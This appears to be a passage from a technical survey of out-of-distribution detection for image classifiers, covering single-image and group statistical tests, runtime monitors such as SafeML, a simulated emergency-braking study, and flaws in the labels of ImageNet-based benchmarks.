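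How the pictures are prepared can matter more than the detection method. Bomatter and colleagues shrank the face pictures to the size of CIFAR-10 photographs, because enlarging the photographs would have blurred them and made the two groups easy to separate. They cite an earlier detector whose AUROC on these two datasets was 0.999 with enlarged photographs and 0.502 with shrunken faces.

They also damaged CIFAR-10 photographs in 19 ways, such as adding fog or motion blur. The new test had an average AUROC of 0.85, against 0.69 for typicality and 0.59 for density. Its lowest AUROC was 0.60, for changes in contrast. These kinds of damage are covariate shifts, which developers may not want a check to flag.

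The test is known to wrongly flag some ordinary images, even CIFAR-10 photographs, as extremely unusual because the flow doesn't turn large areas of plain background into proper noise. Calibration keeps the overall false-alarm rate at its target, but the false alarms fall mostly on images with such backgrounds.

### Is one image still one observation?

Signal in the Noise partly answers the objection that a single image gives only one observation. If the image is ID, its 3,072 noise values are independent draws, so the test can detect small departures from the expected pattern. For example, if an out-of-distribution source produced noise values with a standard deviation of 1.05 instead of 1, their variance in one image would typically be four standard errors too high.

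However, the image is only one draw from its source. Suppose a faulty camera sends the same ordinary photograph of a dog over and over. The photograph's noise values look like independent draws from a bell curve, so the test accepts it every time, even though the source is very different from the training distribution. The 3,072 values provide strong evidence about whether this image has a particular kind of pattern, but no evidence about how often the source produces such images.

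The test also depends on which flow the developers trained. Suppose we treat each image's 3,072 noise values as a single point in space and apply the same rotation to every point. ID images still produce independent draws from a bell curve, so the rotated flow is as correct as the original. But if an outside image has a checkerboard pattern in its noise and an ordinary distance from the centre, a random rotation would almost certainly scramble the checkerboard into values that pass both tests. The test succeeds because the design and training of real flows leave traces of the image's structure in the noise, which the theory doesn't guarantee.

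A single-image test needs assumptions about the outside source. Bomatter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't control misses without such assumptions, and they calculate a miss rate for one family of sources, whose images produce noise with the wrong spread. Wang and colleagues expected outside pictures to leave vertical patterns, so they made their test more powerful by considering only correlations between rows.

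### What a classifier's features leave out

Most practical checks use a classifier that the developers already have. Li and colleagues used four ImageNet-trained networks and three outside image collections to investigate why one such check, the Mahalanobis distance, fails.

One cause is the overlap described earlier, which remained even for an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on both ID and outside features. On ImageNet-OOD, the hardest collection, the oracle's AUROC was more than five percentage points short of perfect even with the largest network tested, which was trained on internet-scale data.

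In another experiment, they looked for features that hurt detection. They found the directions in which the ID and outside features, taken together, vary most, kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, and recomputed the Mahalanobis distance with whichever number worked best. This raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average.

Irrelevant directions can make distance much less accurate for detecting outside images. Suppose outside images differ from ID images by three standard deviations in one direction and are identical in all others. Measuring distance in that direction alone gives an AUROC of 0.97. Adding 255 directions in which the two groups don't differ lowers the AUROC to about 0.61, because random variation in those directions obscures the difference.

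Developers can't copy this feature selection, because it uses the outside images. The chosen directions also don't transfer, since the 32 best directions for detecting ImageNet-OOD made the same network worse at detecting textures and nature photographs. Methods that try to find irrelevant directions from ID images alone gave little or no improvement on two of the four networks.

The network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks is an extreme case, with an AUROC of only 0.537 for dogs. It had learned its task, since it labelled about 95% of new images from its three classes correctly. But in its features, a dog is close to the training data, even though a person would say that dogs are obviously missing from the training set.

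### Doubt about the label

Scores based on logits instead measure the network's uncertainty about which label to choose. The softmax probabilities show how likely each known class is, assuming the image belongs to one of them. They always add up to 1 over the known classes, so they include no probability that the image belongs to none of them.

A network can be very uncertain about an ID image. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, and more than one label may be right. Li and colleagues found that networks were much less certain about these photographs than about other ImageNet pictures. The photographs are all ID, but when Li and colleagues compared only these with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was about 0.6.

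Networks can also classify unfamiliar images with very little uncertainty. In one test, a small network was trained to distinguish cars from trucks and then tested on images of dogs. It labelled many of the dogs as trucks, with the same distribution of confidence as for real trucks. Larger networks trained on ImageNet had about the same confidence on pictures of striped textures as on in-distribution images, so every logit-based score performed close to chance.

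Adding a "none of these" class to the classifier seems a more direct solution. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none of these". It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but it couldn't reliably reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to the classes it had learned to recognise.

Training a network to be uncertain about a collection of outside images has a similar limitation and another drawback. In their test, it improved detection on most benchmarks but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on pictures of known classes whose appearance had changed.

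### Why Bayesian networks don't solve the problem

A Bayesian neural network keeps many settings of its parameters instead of one, weighted by how well each explains the training data and how plausible it was before seeing that data. If these versions of the network disagree about an image, the training data haven't determined the answer. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty, and many expected it to be high for out-of-distribution images and low for in-distribution ones.

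D'Angelo and Henning give a simple counterexample in which only two functions could have produced the data, and they give different answers for every input. A few observations from a small region are enough to show which function is right, which leaves no uncertainty anywhere, including far from the data. The reasoning is perfectly Bayesian, but it gives no sign that a distant input is outside the training distribution.

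Whether uncertainty grows with distance from the data depends on the assumptions we make before seeing the data. Suppose we know a function's exact value at one nonzero input. If we assume the function is a straight line through the origin, that value fixes the slope, and we can predict the function at any distance with no uncertainty. If we assume only that nearby inputs have similar outputs, the value tells us almost nothing about the function at distant inputs.

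D'Angelo and Henning tested this on simple data with two clusters of points. They used Gaussian processes, which allow exact calculations and describe what Bayesian networks become as their layers grow infinitely wide. With the RBF kernel, a standard smoothness assumption, uncertainty was low near the clusters and high elsewhere, behaving roughly like a constant minus an estimate of the training density. With the assumptions built into an ordinary ReLU network, uncertainty didn't follow the data in this way.

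Finite-width networks gave similar patterns when the researchers sampled their parameters with a slow but accurate method. In these experiments, even exact calculations gave uncertainty poorly suited to detection, although people often blame the poor results of Bayesian networks on crude approximations.

They also trained a separate model on 1,000 images for each pair of handwritten digits. For one pair, the model was much less certain about a valid test digit than about a picture of clothing. These were the digit it was least certain about and the clothing it was most certain about, so the comparison shows that the uncertainties of the two groups overlap, but not how often a check based on uncertainty would make mistakes.

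Good prediction can reduce the uncertainty that detection relies on. In one experiment, the data came from a repeating pattern. A model that assumed repetition had about half the average error on new ID data of a model that assumed only smoothness (0.014 against 0.029). But it was also confident far from the training data, because it assumed the pattern would continue. If the pattern does continue, its predictions there are right, and a user may have no reason to want those inputs flagged. A check that used the model's uncertainty to find OOD inputs would still have missed them.

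Li and colleagues add that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows. They trained a Bayesian final layer to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training images, the range of possible settings for that layer narrowed and OOD detection got worse, approaching that of an ordinary network. But adding ID data doesn't make OOD images any less common.

Miani (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, reports a more favourable result, state-of-the-art detection with large networks. The method varies a network's parameters only in directions that, to a first approximation, leave its predictions on the training data unchanged. If these variations change the prediction for a new image, the training data didn't determine that prediction.

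This is compatible with the two-function example, which shows only that Bayesian reasoning doesn't guarantee detection. It may still work for some networks. Large networks usually have far more parameters than the data can determine, so many directions in parameter space may remain unconstrained even with a big training set. The shrinking uncertainty found by Li and colleagues came from a single layer on fixed features, where the data can determine nearly all the parameters. Even so, the method detects inputs on which the trained network's answer could easily have been different, so it will miss an outside image on which all the variations agree.

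### Networks that have seen only one kind of picture

Standard experiments use training sets with varied content, such as animals and vehicles in many settings, but many practical systems learn from much narrower collections, such as microscope slides from one type of tissue. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) found that networks trained on such narrow collections often miss even extreme changes in their input. Showing a satellite photograph to a network that has seen only slides would be an extreme change.

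Their explanation is that every training image is a slide, so features that distinguish slides from other pictures don't help tell one tissue type from another, and training tends to discard them. The researchers measured this with the effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the features vary. A network trained on six types of colon tissue had 2,048 features per image, but their effective rank was only 5.2. Six of the eight collections in the study showed a similar collapse. The exceptions were photographs of rocks and of waste, where images within a class differ greatly.

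For each collection, they left out about a third of the classes during training, then tested detection of those classes and, separately, of pictures from different domains, including chest X-rays. Their error measure is the share of ID images that a check flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of outside images, which reverses the FPR@95 used so far. A check no better than chance would score 95%. The table gives averages over the eight collections.

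| Score and network | Pictures from other domains | Left-out classes from the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability, ordinary network | 51% | 73% |
| Mahalanobis distance, ordinary network | 26% | 70% |
| Mahalanobis distance, network trained with a teacher | 14% | 59% |
| Mahalanobis distance, teacher alone | 1% | 81% |

The teacher is DINOv2, a network trained without labels on a wide range of pictures. On its own, it detects images from other domains almost perfectly but is close to useless for left-out classes, because its features barely separate a new type of tissue from the other slides. The same score on the same features can therefore work very well or hardly at all, depending on the kind of outside image.

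To combine the strengths of both networks, Yang and colleagues trained the ordinary network to predict part of the teacher's features while it learned the labels. They first removed the part of those features that separates the classes, which left mostly information about style and image type. On the colon slides, this training raised the effective rank from 5.2 to 12.1. Classification accuracy stayed about the same or improved on most collections, but fell by 4.1 percentage points on photographs of yoga poses. After training, the network runs without the teacher.

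The collapse in the ordinary networks was partial. In 28 of 30 tests on the six collapsed collections, outside images had more variation than ID images in the directions that training had suppressed. That may be why the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to directions with little ID variation, did much better than the softmax score on other domains. It had little advantage on left-out classes. Even with the teacher, a check that caught 95% of the images from those classes would have flagged 59% of ID images, too many for practical use.

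## Experiments that test many images together

Scoring a group of images from one source, instead of a single image, can greatly improve detection. In the earlier example with two bell curves, testing 25 draws together instead of one cut the error rate from 31% to 0.6%. Experiments with photographs show similar gains, although some differences go undetected even in large groups.

### Why typicality needs a large group

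Information theorists define typicality for sequences of draws. Let *H* be the entropy of a distribution *p*, which is the average of −log *p*(*x*) over everything the distribution produces. A sequence of *N* independent draws is typical if

$$\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} -\log p(x_n) \;-\; H\right| \le \varepsilon$$

for some small ε. If *N* is large enough, a sequence drawn from *p* has a probability above 1 − ε of being typical. This follows from the law of large numbers, because the average of many independent values is probably close to its expected value.

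That guarantee does not hold for small *N*. In the earlier string of digits, each digit is 1 with probability 75% and otherwise 0. Using logarithms to base 2, a 1 contributes 0.415 to the sum, a 0 contributes 2, and the entropy is 0.811. With ε = 0.1, a single digit is never typical, because both values differ from 0.811 by more than 0.1. A string of 100 digits is typical about 87% of the time, and a string of 1,000 almost always.

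*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* justifies testing a single image by treating its pixel values as the draws. This reasoning holds for the earlier Gaussian example but not reliably for photographs, because their neighbouring pixels are closely related.

### Results by group size

The paper's test averages −log *p* over a group of *M* images and measures how far this average is from the average for the training images. The threshold is the 99th percentile of this distance across 50 random groups of *M* images drawn from 5,000 held-out images. The table shows the share of out-of-distribution groups that the test flagged when it used Glow, the flow described in the previous section. The test flagged at most 2% of in-distribution groups.

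| Trained on | Group drawn from | 2 images | 10 images | 25 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Clothing | Letters | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

When the group contains only one image, this test is a single-image typicality check, and we can estimate its performance from the result for pairs. Suppose the log-densities of CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers follow bell curves of equal width. A test that flags 42% of pairs of house-number images would then flag about 18% of single images and 99.7% of groups of ten. It would flag even fewer single images if the log-densities of house numbers vary less than those of the photographs.

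A larger group reduces the random variation in the average, but it can't reveal a difference that the score doesn't measure. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of groups from CIFAR-100, even with 150 images per group. The two collections contain different images, although the paper explains the result by calling CIFAR-10 a subset of CIFAR-100. A more likely reason is that both came from the same larger set of pictures. With a Glow trained on faces, the average for CIFAR images was closer to the training average than the average for new faces was, so no threshold could have flagged the CIFAR images without also flagging the new faces.

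Another statistic may detect a difference that the typicality test misses. With PixelCNN, a different density model, the typicality test flagged 1% of groups of 25 letters. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which tests whether images in a group resemble one another more than they resemble training images, flagged every group of ten. The paper measured resemblance by comparing how the model's density responds to small changes in each pixel.

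### From ten images to ten thousand

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared many ways of testing whether two sets of images come from the same distribution. The best method overall runs both sets through an ordinary classifier and compares the probabilities it gives to each label. For each label, the method computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest difference, over all values *z*, between the shares of the two sets whose probability for that label is at most *z*. With ten labels there are ten chances of a false alarm, so the method reports a difference only if at least one label has a p-value below 0.5%, instead of 5%.

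The experiments altered the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets in ten ways, including adding noise, rotating images and removing images of one class. The table shows how often the best method detected the change.

| Change | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All changes | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Small changes | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Large changes | 32% | 82% | 96% | 100% |
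| Changes affecting 10% of images | 11% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| Changes affecting every image | 26% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

No single-image check could detect that images of one class had been removed, because every remaining image is ordinary. The group test detected the removal 7% of the time with 200 images and 70% of the time with 10,000.

The method also found a difference between the official training and test images of MNIST, which researchers normally assume come from the same distribution. Sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, and a direct comparison of the two sets of sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The difference didn't seem to harm the classifier. In another experiment, the tests detected that objects had been photographed from new angles, but the classifier remained accurate. Testing a large enough group of images can therefore reveal differences that don't matter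 to the user.

*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) repeated the experiments with 10%, 50% and 100% of the images altered. It reports that adversarial changes, which are small alterations chosen to make a network give the wrong label, were especially hard to detect when they affected few images.

Later tests need fewer new images in some cases. Many tests use part of the new group to learn what distinguishes it from the training images, which leaves fewer images for testing. *LOTTERY* (Tian, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead learns several scores from reference images alone, such as the Mahalanobis distance and the distance to the nearest neighbours. It averages each score over the new group and combines the results. To set the threshold, it computes the same statistic for random groups of the same size, drawn from a pool of the new images and held-out reference images.

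One test used adversarial versions of CIFAR-10 photographs, with 100 reference images and a 5% false-alarm rate. The proposed method flagged 81% of pairs, 97% of groups of four and nearly all groups of ten, while the best competing method flagged only 15% of pairs. For groups of four, increasing the reference set from 40 images to 100 raised detection from 79% to 93%. But extra reference images can't remove the uncertainty that comes from having only four new images.

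*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, November 2026) compares single-image and group tests on the same aerial photographs. Almansour and Tonguz trained networks on one collection and tested them on another with matching classes. One network's accuracy fell from 98% to 84%. Six single-image scores detected this change with AUROCs of only 0.71 to 0.77. Group tests on windows of 16, 32 and 64 images generally detected it more often as the window grew, and one had a consistently high detection rate even with 16. However, the detection rate counts only windows from the new collection, so a test that flagged every window would have a detection rate of 100%.

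### SafeML and the moving window

SafeML, a method from 2020, tests groups of inputs while a system is in use. Before deployment, developers store the distribution of each feature in the training data, separately for each class. During operation, it collects a window of inputs, sorts them by predicted label and compares each group's feature distributions with those stored for that class. Sorting by label leaves fewer inputs for each comparison.

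The comparison can use several distances between distributions. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance depends on how many values have moved, while the Wasserstein distance also depends on how far. Suppose every training value is 0.5, and 10% of the values in the window are 0.9 instead. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 0.1 and the Wasserstein distance is 0.04. If those 10% were 5, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance would still be 0.1, but the Wasserstein distance would rise to 0.45.

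If the distance is below the threshold, the system accepts the classifier's output. If it is slightly above, the monitor can collect more data, and if it is far above, a human operator can take over. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) report in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* that the German specification DIN SPEC 92005 on uncertainty in machine learning cites SafeML.

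The original method didn't specify how large the window or the threshold should be. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022), in *Keep your Distance*, chose the window size by power analysis. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference that really exists. To compare the averages of two groups of *n* independent values, the standard approximation is

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{\text{power}})^2}{d^2}$$

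where *d* is the difference between the averages in standard deviations, α is the false-alarm rate and each *z* is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the curve below it. For 5% false alarms and 80% power, a difference of 0.5 requires 63 values per group. A difference of 0.25 requires about 250.

Farhad and colleagues estimated *d* from their development data, which came from a driving simulator. Their classifiers labelled driving as safe, moderate or dangerous. The largest sample size from the analysis was 91. They multiplied it by 1.3 and rounded the result to 120 frames, or four seconds at 30 frames per second. This window suits differences at least as large as those in the development data. A smaller difference would need a longer window, and developers can't calculate how long without assuming the size of the difference.

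To set the threshold, they measured the distance between a sample of training data and the test points that the classifier got wrong. They then raised the threshold a tenth of a standard deviation at a time and counted the alarms. A window counted as correct if the classifier labelled at least 96 of its 120 frames correctly, and as wrong if it labelled none correctly. This excludes the windows in between, which are probably the hardest to judge. For moderate driving, they found suitable thresholds for most of the distances. For dangerous driving, the trade-off between correct and false alarms was much worse.

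They also tested the method on traffic signs, with one class left out of training. Groups of misclassified signs, most of them from the missing class, were completely separable from groups of correctly classified signs. A car would usually encounter a mix of the two, which makes the difference harder to detect. *Q-SafeML* (2025) still describes setting the threshold as a challenge.

### An emergency brake in the rain

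*Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022) studies a case in which a late alarm can cause a crash. A simulated car uses a camera and a neural network to estimate its distance from a stopped car ahead, then brakes. Cai and Koutsoukos trained the network in little or no rain, at settings from 0 to 20 on a scale up to 100, and treated heavier rain as out-of-distribution. In one simulated run, heavy rain caused an error of almost nine metres in the distance estimate, and the cars collided.

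They found that checks based on a single input typically raise many false alarms, so they tried two ways of combining evidence. The first uses a variational autoencoder, which reconstructs each frame from a short code. This method draws several slightly different codes for the same frame and computes a conformal p-value from each reconstruction's error. The second uses a network trained to map ordinary frames close to a central point. This method computes one p-value per frame from the distance to that point, then combines the p-values of the latest *N* frames.

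Both combine the p-values with a version of the martingale described earlier:

$$M = \int_0^1 \prod_{i=1}^{N} \varepsilon\, p_i^{\,\varepsilon - 1}\, d\varepsilon$$

If ε were fixed at 0.5, each factor would be $0.5/\sqrt{p}$, as before. Averaging over all values of ε avoids choosing one. The autoencoder method then keeps a running total across frames. For each frame, it adds log *M*, subtracts a constant and resets any negative total to zero. It raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

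In 200 simulated runs, 108 stayed within the training conditions and 92 did not. Across the settings in the main comparison, the methods raised at most two false alarms and detected all 92 runs that left those conditions. The average delay was 12 to 24 frames, or 0.6 to 1.2 seconds. A car at the initial speed of 90 to 100 km/h travels roughly 15 to 33 metres in that time. Part of the delay occurred because the rain increased gradually, so the change was small at first.

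Cai and Koutsoukos searched for settings that gave few false alarms and a short delay, so their results partly reflect that search. Even zero false alarms in 108 runs is consistent with a rate of up to 2.7% per run, at 95% confidence. If runs last about seven seconds, like one they describe, a 2.7% rate would mean about 14 false alarms per hour of driving.

They also used real recordings, with training images from a cloudy freeway drive and outside images from a sunny residential one. The methods raised no false alarms in 50 ordinary sequences and missed at most one of 50 outside sequences, with average delays of about 1.4 to 2.3 seconds. But all the outside sequences came from the same recorded drive, so they don't show how well the methods detect other changes.

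### Many numbers from one scene

All the codes drawn for one frame come from the same observation of the road, so extra draws can average out randomness in the codes but not the autoencoder's difficulty in reconstructing what the frame shows. When the autoencoder couldn't accurately reconstruct an ordinary speed-limit sign, the evidence that the frames were out of distribution rose until the car had passed the sign.

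Treating such draws as independent can greatly exaggerate the evidence. Suppose ten codes drawn from one frame all give a p-value of 0.01. With ε = 0.5, the product is 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, although a single p-value of 0.01 justifies a factor of only 5. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that the p-values aren't independent and set the alarm threshold by experiment. Before they added the running total, the combined scores for ordinary and outside frames still overlapped by about 32%. Most of the reduction in false alarms therefore came from using more frames rather than drawing more codes.

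Arshadizadeh and colleagues use a SafeML distance to compare the red, green and blue values in a single picture of a traffic sign with those in the training data. As with the pixel-noise test in the previous section, the thousands of values in one picture are still a single observation of its source.

Several photographs of the same scene also provide less information about the source than photographs of different scenes. Suppose scores have a variance of 1, with 0.9 due to differences between scenes and 0.1 due to changes in angle, glare and camera noise. An outside source raises the average score by 1, and the check uses the midpoint as its cut-off. If the scores follow bell curves, the error rates are:

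| What the check averages | Error rate |
|---|---|
| One photograph | 31% |
| 25 photographs of one scene | 30% |
| 25 photographs of independent scenes | 0.6% |

Repeated views are more useful for learning about the scene itself. If glare makes a familiar sign look strange in one frame, the next few frames may show it clearly.

Suppose the scores of consecutive video frames have a correlation of 0.9, the scores of frames two apart have a correlation of 0.9², and so on. The average of 120 frames is then about as precise as the average of seven independent images. If a two-sided test is designed to raise false alarms 5% of the time on 120 independent images, it would raise them about 64% of the time on these frames.

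Developers can correct the false-alarm rate by calibrating on whole windows of video from separate drives, but the window still contains only about seven images' worth of information. Cai and Koutsoukos used windows of at least ten frames. In the braking simulation, the correlation fell below 0.1 for frames more than nine apart, so a ten-frame window contains only about one or two nearly independent observations. Rabanser and colleagues leave such correlated data as an open problem.

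### Certainty takes time

Testing a group of images together doesn't identify which ones are unusual, so some researchers add a second step. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017), Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues could detect an attack from a batch of about 50 manipulated inputs but needed a separate detector for individual inputs. Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a classifier to separate the new images from the training images, then showing people the ones it most confidently identifies as new. Those images can help explain a change, but their ranking doesn't establish where any one of them came from.

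The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, like an average, can fail to reveal one strange image in an otherwise ordinary window. In a window of 120 images, changing one image changes the distance by at most 1/120, or about 0.008. With a large training set and independent images, the distance must exceed about 0.124 for a p-value below 5%. If the rest of the window matches the training distribution exactly, at least 15 images must be unusual before the test flags the window. At 30 frames per second, an object could therefore appear for almost half a second without causing an alarm. The Wasserstein distance can react to a single image if its value is extreme enough, but then one unusual but harmless image can also cause a false alarm.

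Collecting independent images takes time. If a camera takes one independent image per second, the 25th arrives 24 seconds after the first. The table shows this delay for the example of N(0,1) against N(1,1), with a car travelling at 50 km/h.

| Images | Wait after the first image | Error rate | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 seconds | 31% | 0 metres |
| 9 | 8 seconds | 6.7% | 111 metres |
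| 25 | 24 seconds | 0.6% | 333 metres |

If the check always averages the latest 25 images, it can detect a change of source before all 25 come from the new source. It has about an even chance of raising an alarm once 12 or 13 images from the new source have arrived, which is half the window. Taking images faster would shorten the wait but make them less independent.

The delay is acceptable for a change that persists and does harm slowly, such as gradual wear in a camera that inspects factory parts, but it is too long for an object that appears just ahead of a car. Developers can run a single-image check alongside a window test, but a false alarm from either will interrupt the system.

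## Benchmarks and human judgements of which images lie outside

To count a detector's errors, researchers need labels for which test images are ID and which are OOD. In most benchmarks, they label whole collections as ID or OOD without looking at the individual images. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark mentioned earlier, describes two sources of OOD images: a different dataset, or classes from the same dataset that researchers leave out of training.

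The inside collection is often ImageNet-1k, the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, with its 50,000 validation images as the ID test set. Its classes cover so many everyday things that photographs showing none of them are hard to find.

### ImageNet objects in outside collections

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the outside collections that researchers commonly pair with ImageNet. They counted the images that showed an object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, ignoring unclear cases. Some of these objects appeared because the collections' classes overlap, as with "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Others appeared by accident, such as an aeroplane in a picture of the sky or a zebra in a picture of stripes.

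In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) later measured how much these images affect the scores. They used EVA02-L, a strong ImageNet classifier, with the best of 21 detectors for each set of images. The last column covers only the inspected images that showed no ImageNet object.

| Outside collection | Images with an ImageNet object | FPR@95, full collection | FPR@95, cleaned sample |
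|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

Mislabelled images in a benchmark can lower the score of a better network. In one example from Bitterwolf and colleagues, a picture labelled "flying fox" has oranges in the background, and orange is an ImageNet class. A strong network confidently recognised the oranges, which the benchmark counted as a miss. A weaker network classified the picture as "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, so the detector flagged it as out-of-distribution and the benchmark counted that as correct.

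On Places, a detector that accepted 95% of the images with ImageNet objects and rejected all the others would have an FPR@95 of about 57%. The real detector did much better, at 25.3%, so it must have flagged most of the Places images that contain ImageNet objects. Flagging them was wrong if "OOD" is defined by content, but if it means "from another source", every image in Places is OOD and there is no contamination to remove.

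### Two cleaner collections

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a new collection of out-of-distribution (OOD) images called NINCO, for "No ImageNet Class Objects". It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and the researchers checked every image themselves. They had to decide exactly what some labels mean. One ImageNet class, for example, lists "orangutan" alongside the Latin name of the Bornean species. A Sumatran orangutan fits the word but not the Latin name, so they decided it could not fairly be called OOD. They left out any image they found ambiguous.

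Results on NINCO vary greatly between classes. The best combination of network and detector accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which networks often mistake for sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which they mistake for bagels. Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested artificial images that any detector should flag. The Mahalanobis distance, used with one common network, accepted every completely black, white or grey image, which a broken or covered camera could easily produce.

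NINCO takes most of its images from outside ImageNet, so they may also differ from ImageNet photographs in style or quality, and a detector could succeed by using those differences. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tried to remove this shortcut by taking outside images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that ImageNet-1k came from. They excluded the 1,000 ID classes, every broader or narrower class, and pairs that people can't reliably tell apart in a photograph, such as violin and viola. The dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

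When the difference in style was reduced, newer detectors did little better than the maximum softmax probability at finding new classes. They reacted more to changes in appearance. When Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the network's label stayed the same, but the picture's rank fell by almost 40% on two newer scores. The earlier gains of these detectors may therefore have come partly from detecting that images came from a different collection.

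Even this collection required choices that another team could have made differently. A network trained to separate dogs from vehicles may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, so a cat could count as either a new class or an unusual example of a known one. Yang and colleagues also dropped all classes of living things, because ImageNet's hierarchy sorts them inconsistently, so the collection can't test the confusion between seals and sea lions. *ICONIC-444* adds that developers often pretrain networks on ImageNet-21K, so a network may already have seen the "outside" images. Li and colleagues used this collection for the oracle experiment described earlier, in which even a classifier trained on outside examples made errors.

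### When people can't draw the line

In the brightness experiment described earlier, the photographs get brighter with no obvious point at which they become OOD, and people also find the brightest ones hard to judge. Guérin and colleagues ask whether the brightest picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog. If people can't answer that, they can't use the label to decide whether the picture is ID.

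One response is to ask several people and keep only the images on which they agree. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) did this in *ViM* to build OpenImage-O, keeping pictures from a large set of Flickr photographs that two independent annotators both called OOD. This worked much better than relying on class names, since only 4.9% of the OpenImage-O sample that Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected showed an ImageNet object. Guérin and colleagues object that images that are hard for people may not be hard for a network. They also ask what should happen to images that are less clearly OOD. A camera in use will still record such images, and a benchmark that omits them can't measure how a detector handles them.

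Guérin and colleagues prefer to grade a monitor on whether it catches the network's errors rather than on whether it detects OOD images, because researchers can check errors against the correct labels. To show that the two goals differ, they simulated a perfect OOD detector on 27 sets of outside images with two networks. Even when the outside images showed new classes, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also mislabels some ID images. When the outside images were brightened, blurred or otherwise altered, it missed more errors and rejected many correct answers. The ranking of six real monitors also changed when the researchers graded them on catching the network's errors instead of OOD images.

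The share of errors that a perfect OOD detector misses depends on how many outside images the test contains. Suppose a network mislabels 6% of ID images and every image of a new class. In a test with 10,000 ID images and 10,000 images of new classes, it makes 10,600 errors, and the perfect detector catches 94% of them. If only ten images in 10,000 are outside, the network makes about 609 errors and the detector catches ten, or 1.6%. For any system that rarely encounters new classes, the case for monitoring errors directly is therefore stronger than it appears from the published figures.

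An answer key based on errors still needs correct labels, and the labels of ImageNet itself are often wrong.

### Outside images in ImageNet's own test set

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with seven trained annotators and help from AI models. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images showed objects from more than one class, and 3.8% showed no object from any of the 1,000 classes. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), which covers 625 of the classes, puts the share of images with no such object at about 5%.

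At first the annotators labelled every visible object, but some objects were only a few dozen pixels wide, and finding them depended on how hard the annotator looked. Volkov and colleagues changed the task partway through to labelling objects that stand out at first sight. NINCO uses a stricter rule that excludes an image if an ImageNet object is even partly visible. A photograph of a street with a tiny car in the distance could therefore count as showing no ImageNet object under Volkov and colleagues' revised rule but be excluded under NINCO's.

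In September 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues published a benchmark built from the images that this relabelling had left without a class. For each of the 2,597 candidates, two annotators independently studied evidence that included an AI model's description, reverse image search results and examples of similar ImageNet classes. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and they kept the image only if all three agreed on what it showed.

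| First verdict | Candidates | Confirmed outside | Showed an ImageNet object | Still ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No ImageNet class" | 474 | 205 | 197 | 72 |
| "Uncertain" | 2,123 | 450 | 765 | 908 |
| Total | 2,597 | 655 | 962 | 980 |

The second team overturned 42% of the first team's firm verdicts that an image belonged to no class, even though both teams had trained annotators and good tools. The 655 confirmed images became Fi-ImageNet-1k. They include a Denison barb (a tropical fish) labelled "electric ray" in ImageNet and a cloudy sky labelled "wool".

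Detectors did badly on these images. Random guessing would give an FPR@95 of 95%, and the best of 30 ImageNet classifiers, each tested with 21 detectors, reached 64.4%. Models that match images with text did better when the researchers gave them extra names for things outside the 1,000 classes. The check used with these models divides an image's similarity to the ImageNet names by its similarity to all the names, so an image that matches an extra name better is scored as more unusual. With names generated by another AI model, the best FPR@95 was just over 51%, the lowest for any usable combination in the study.

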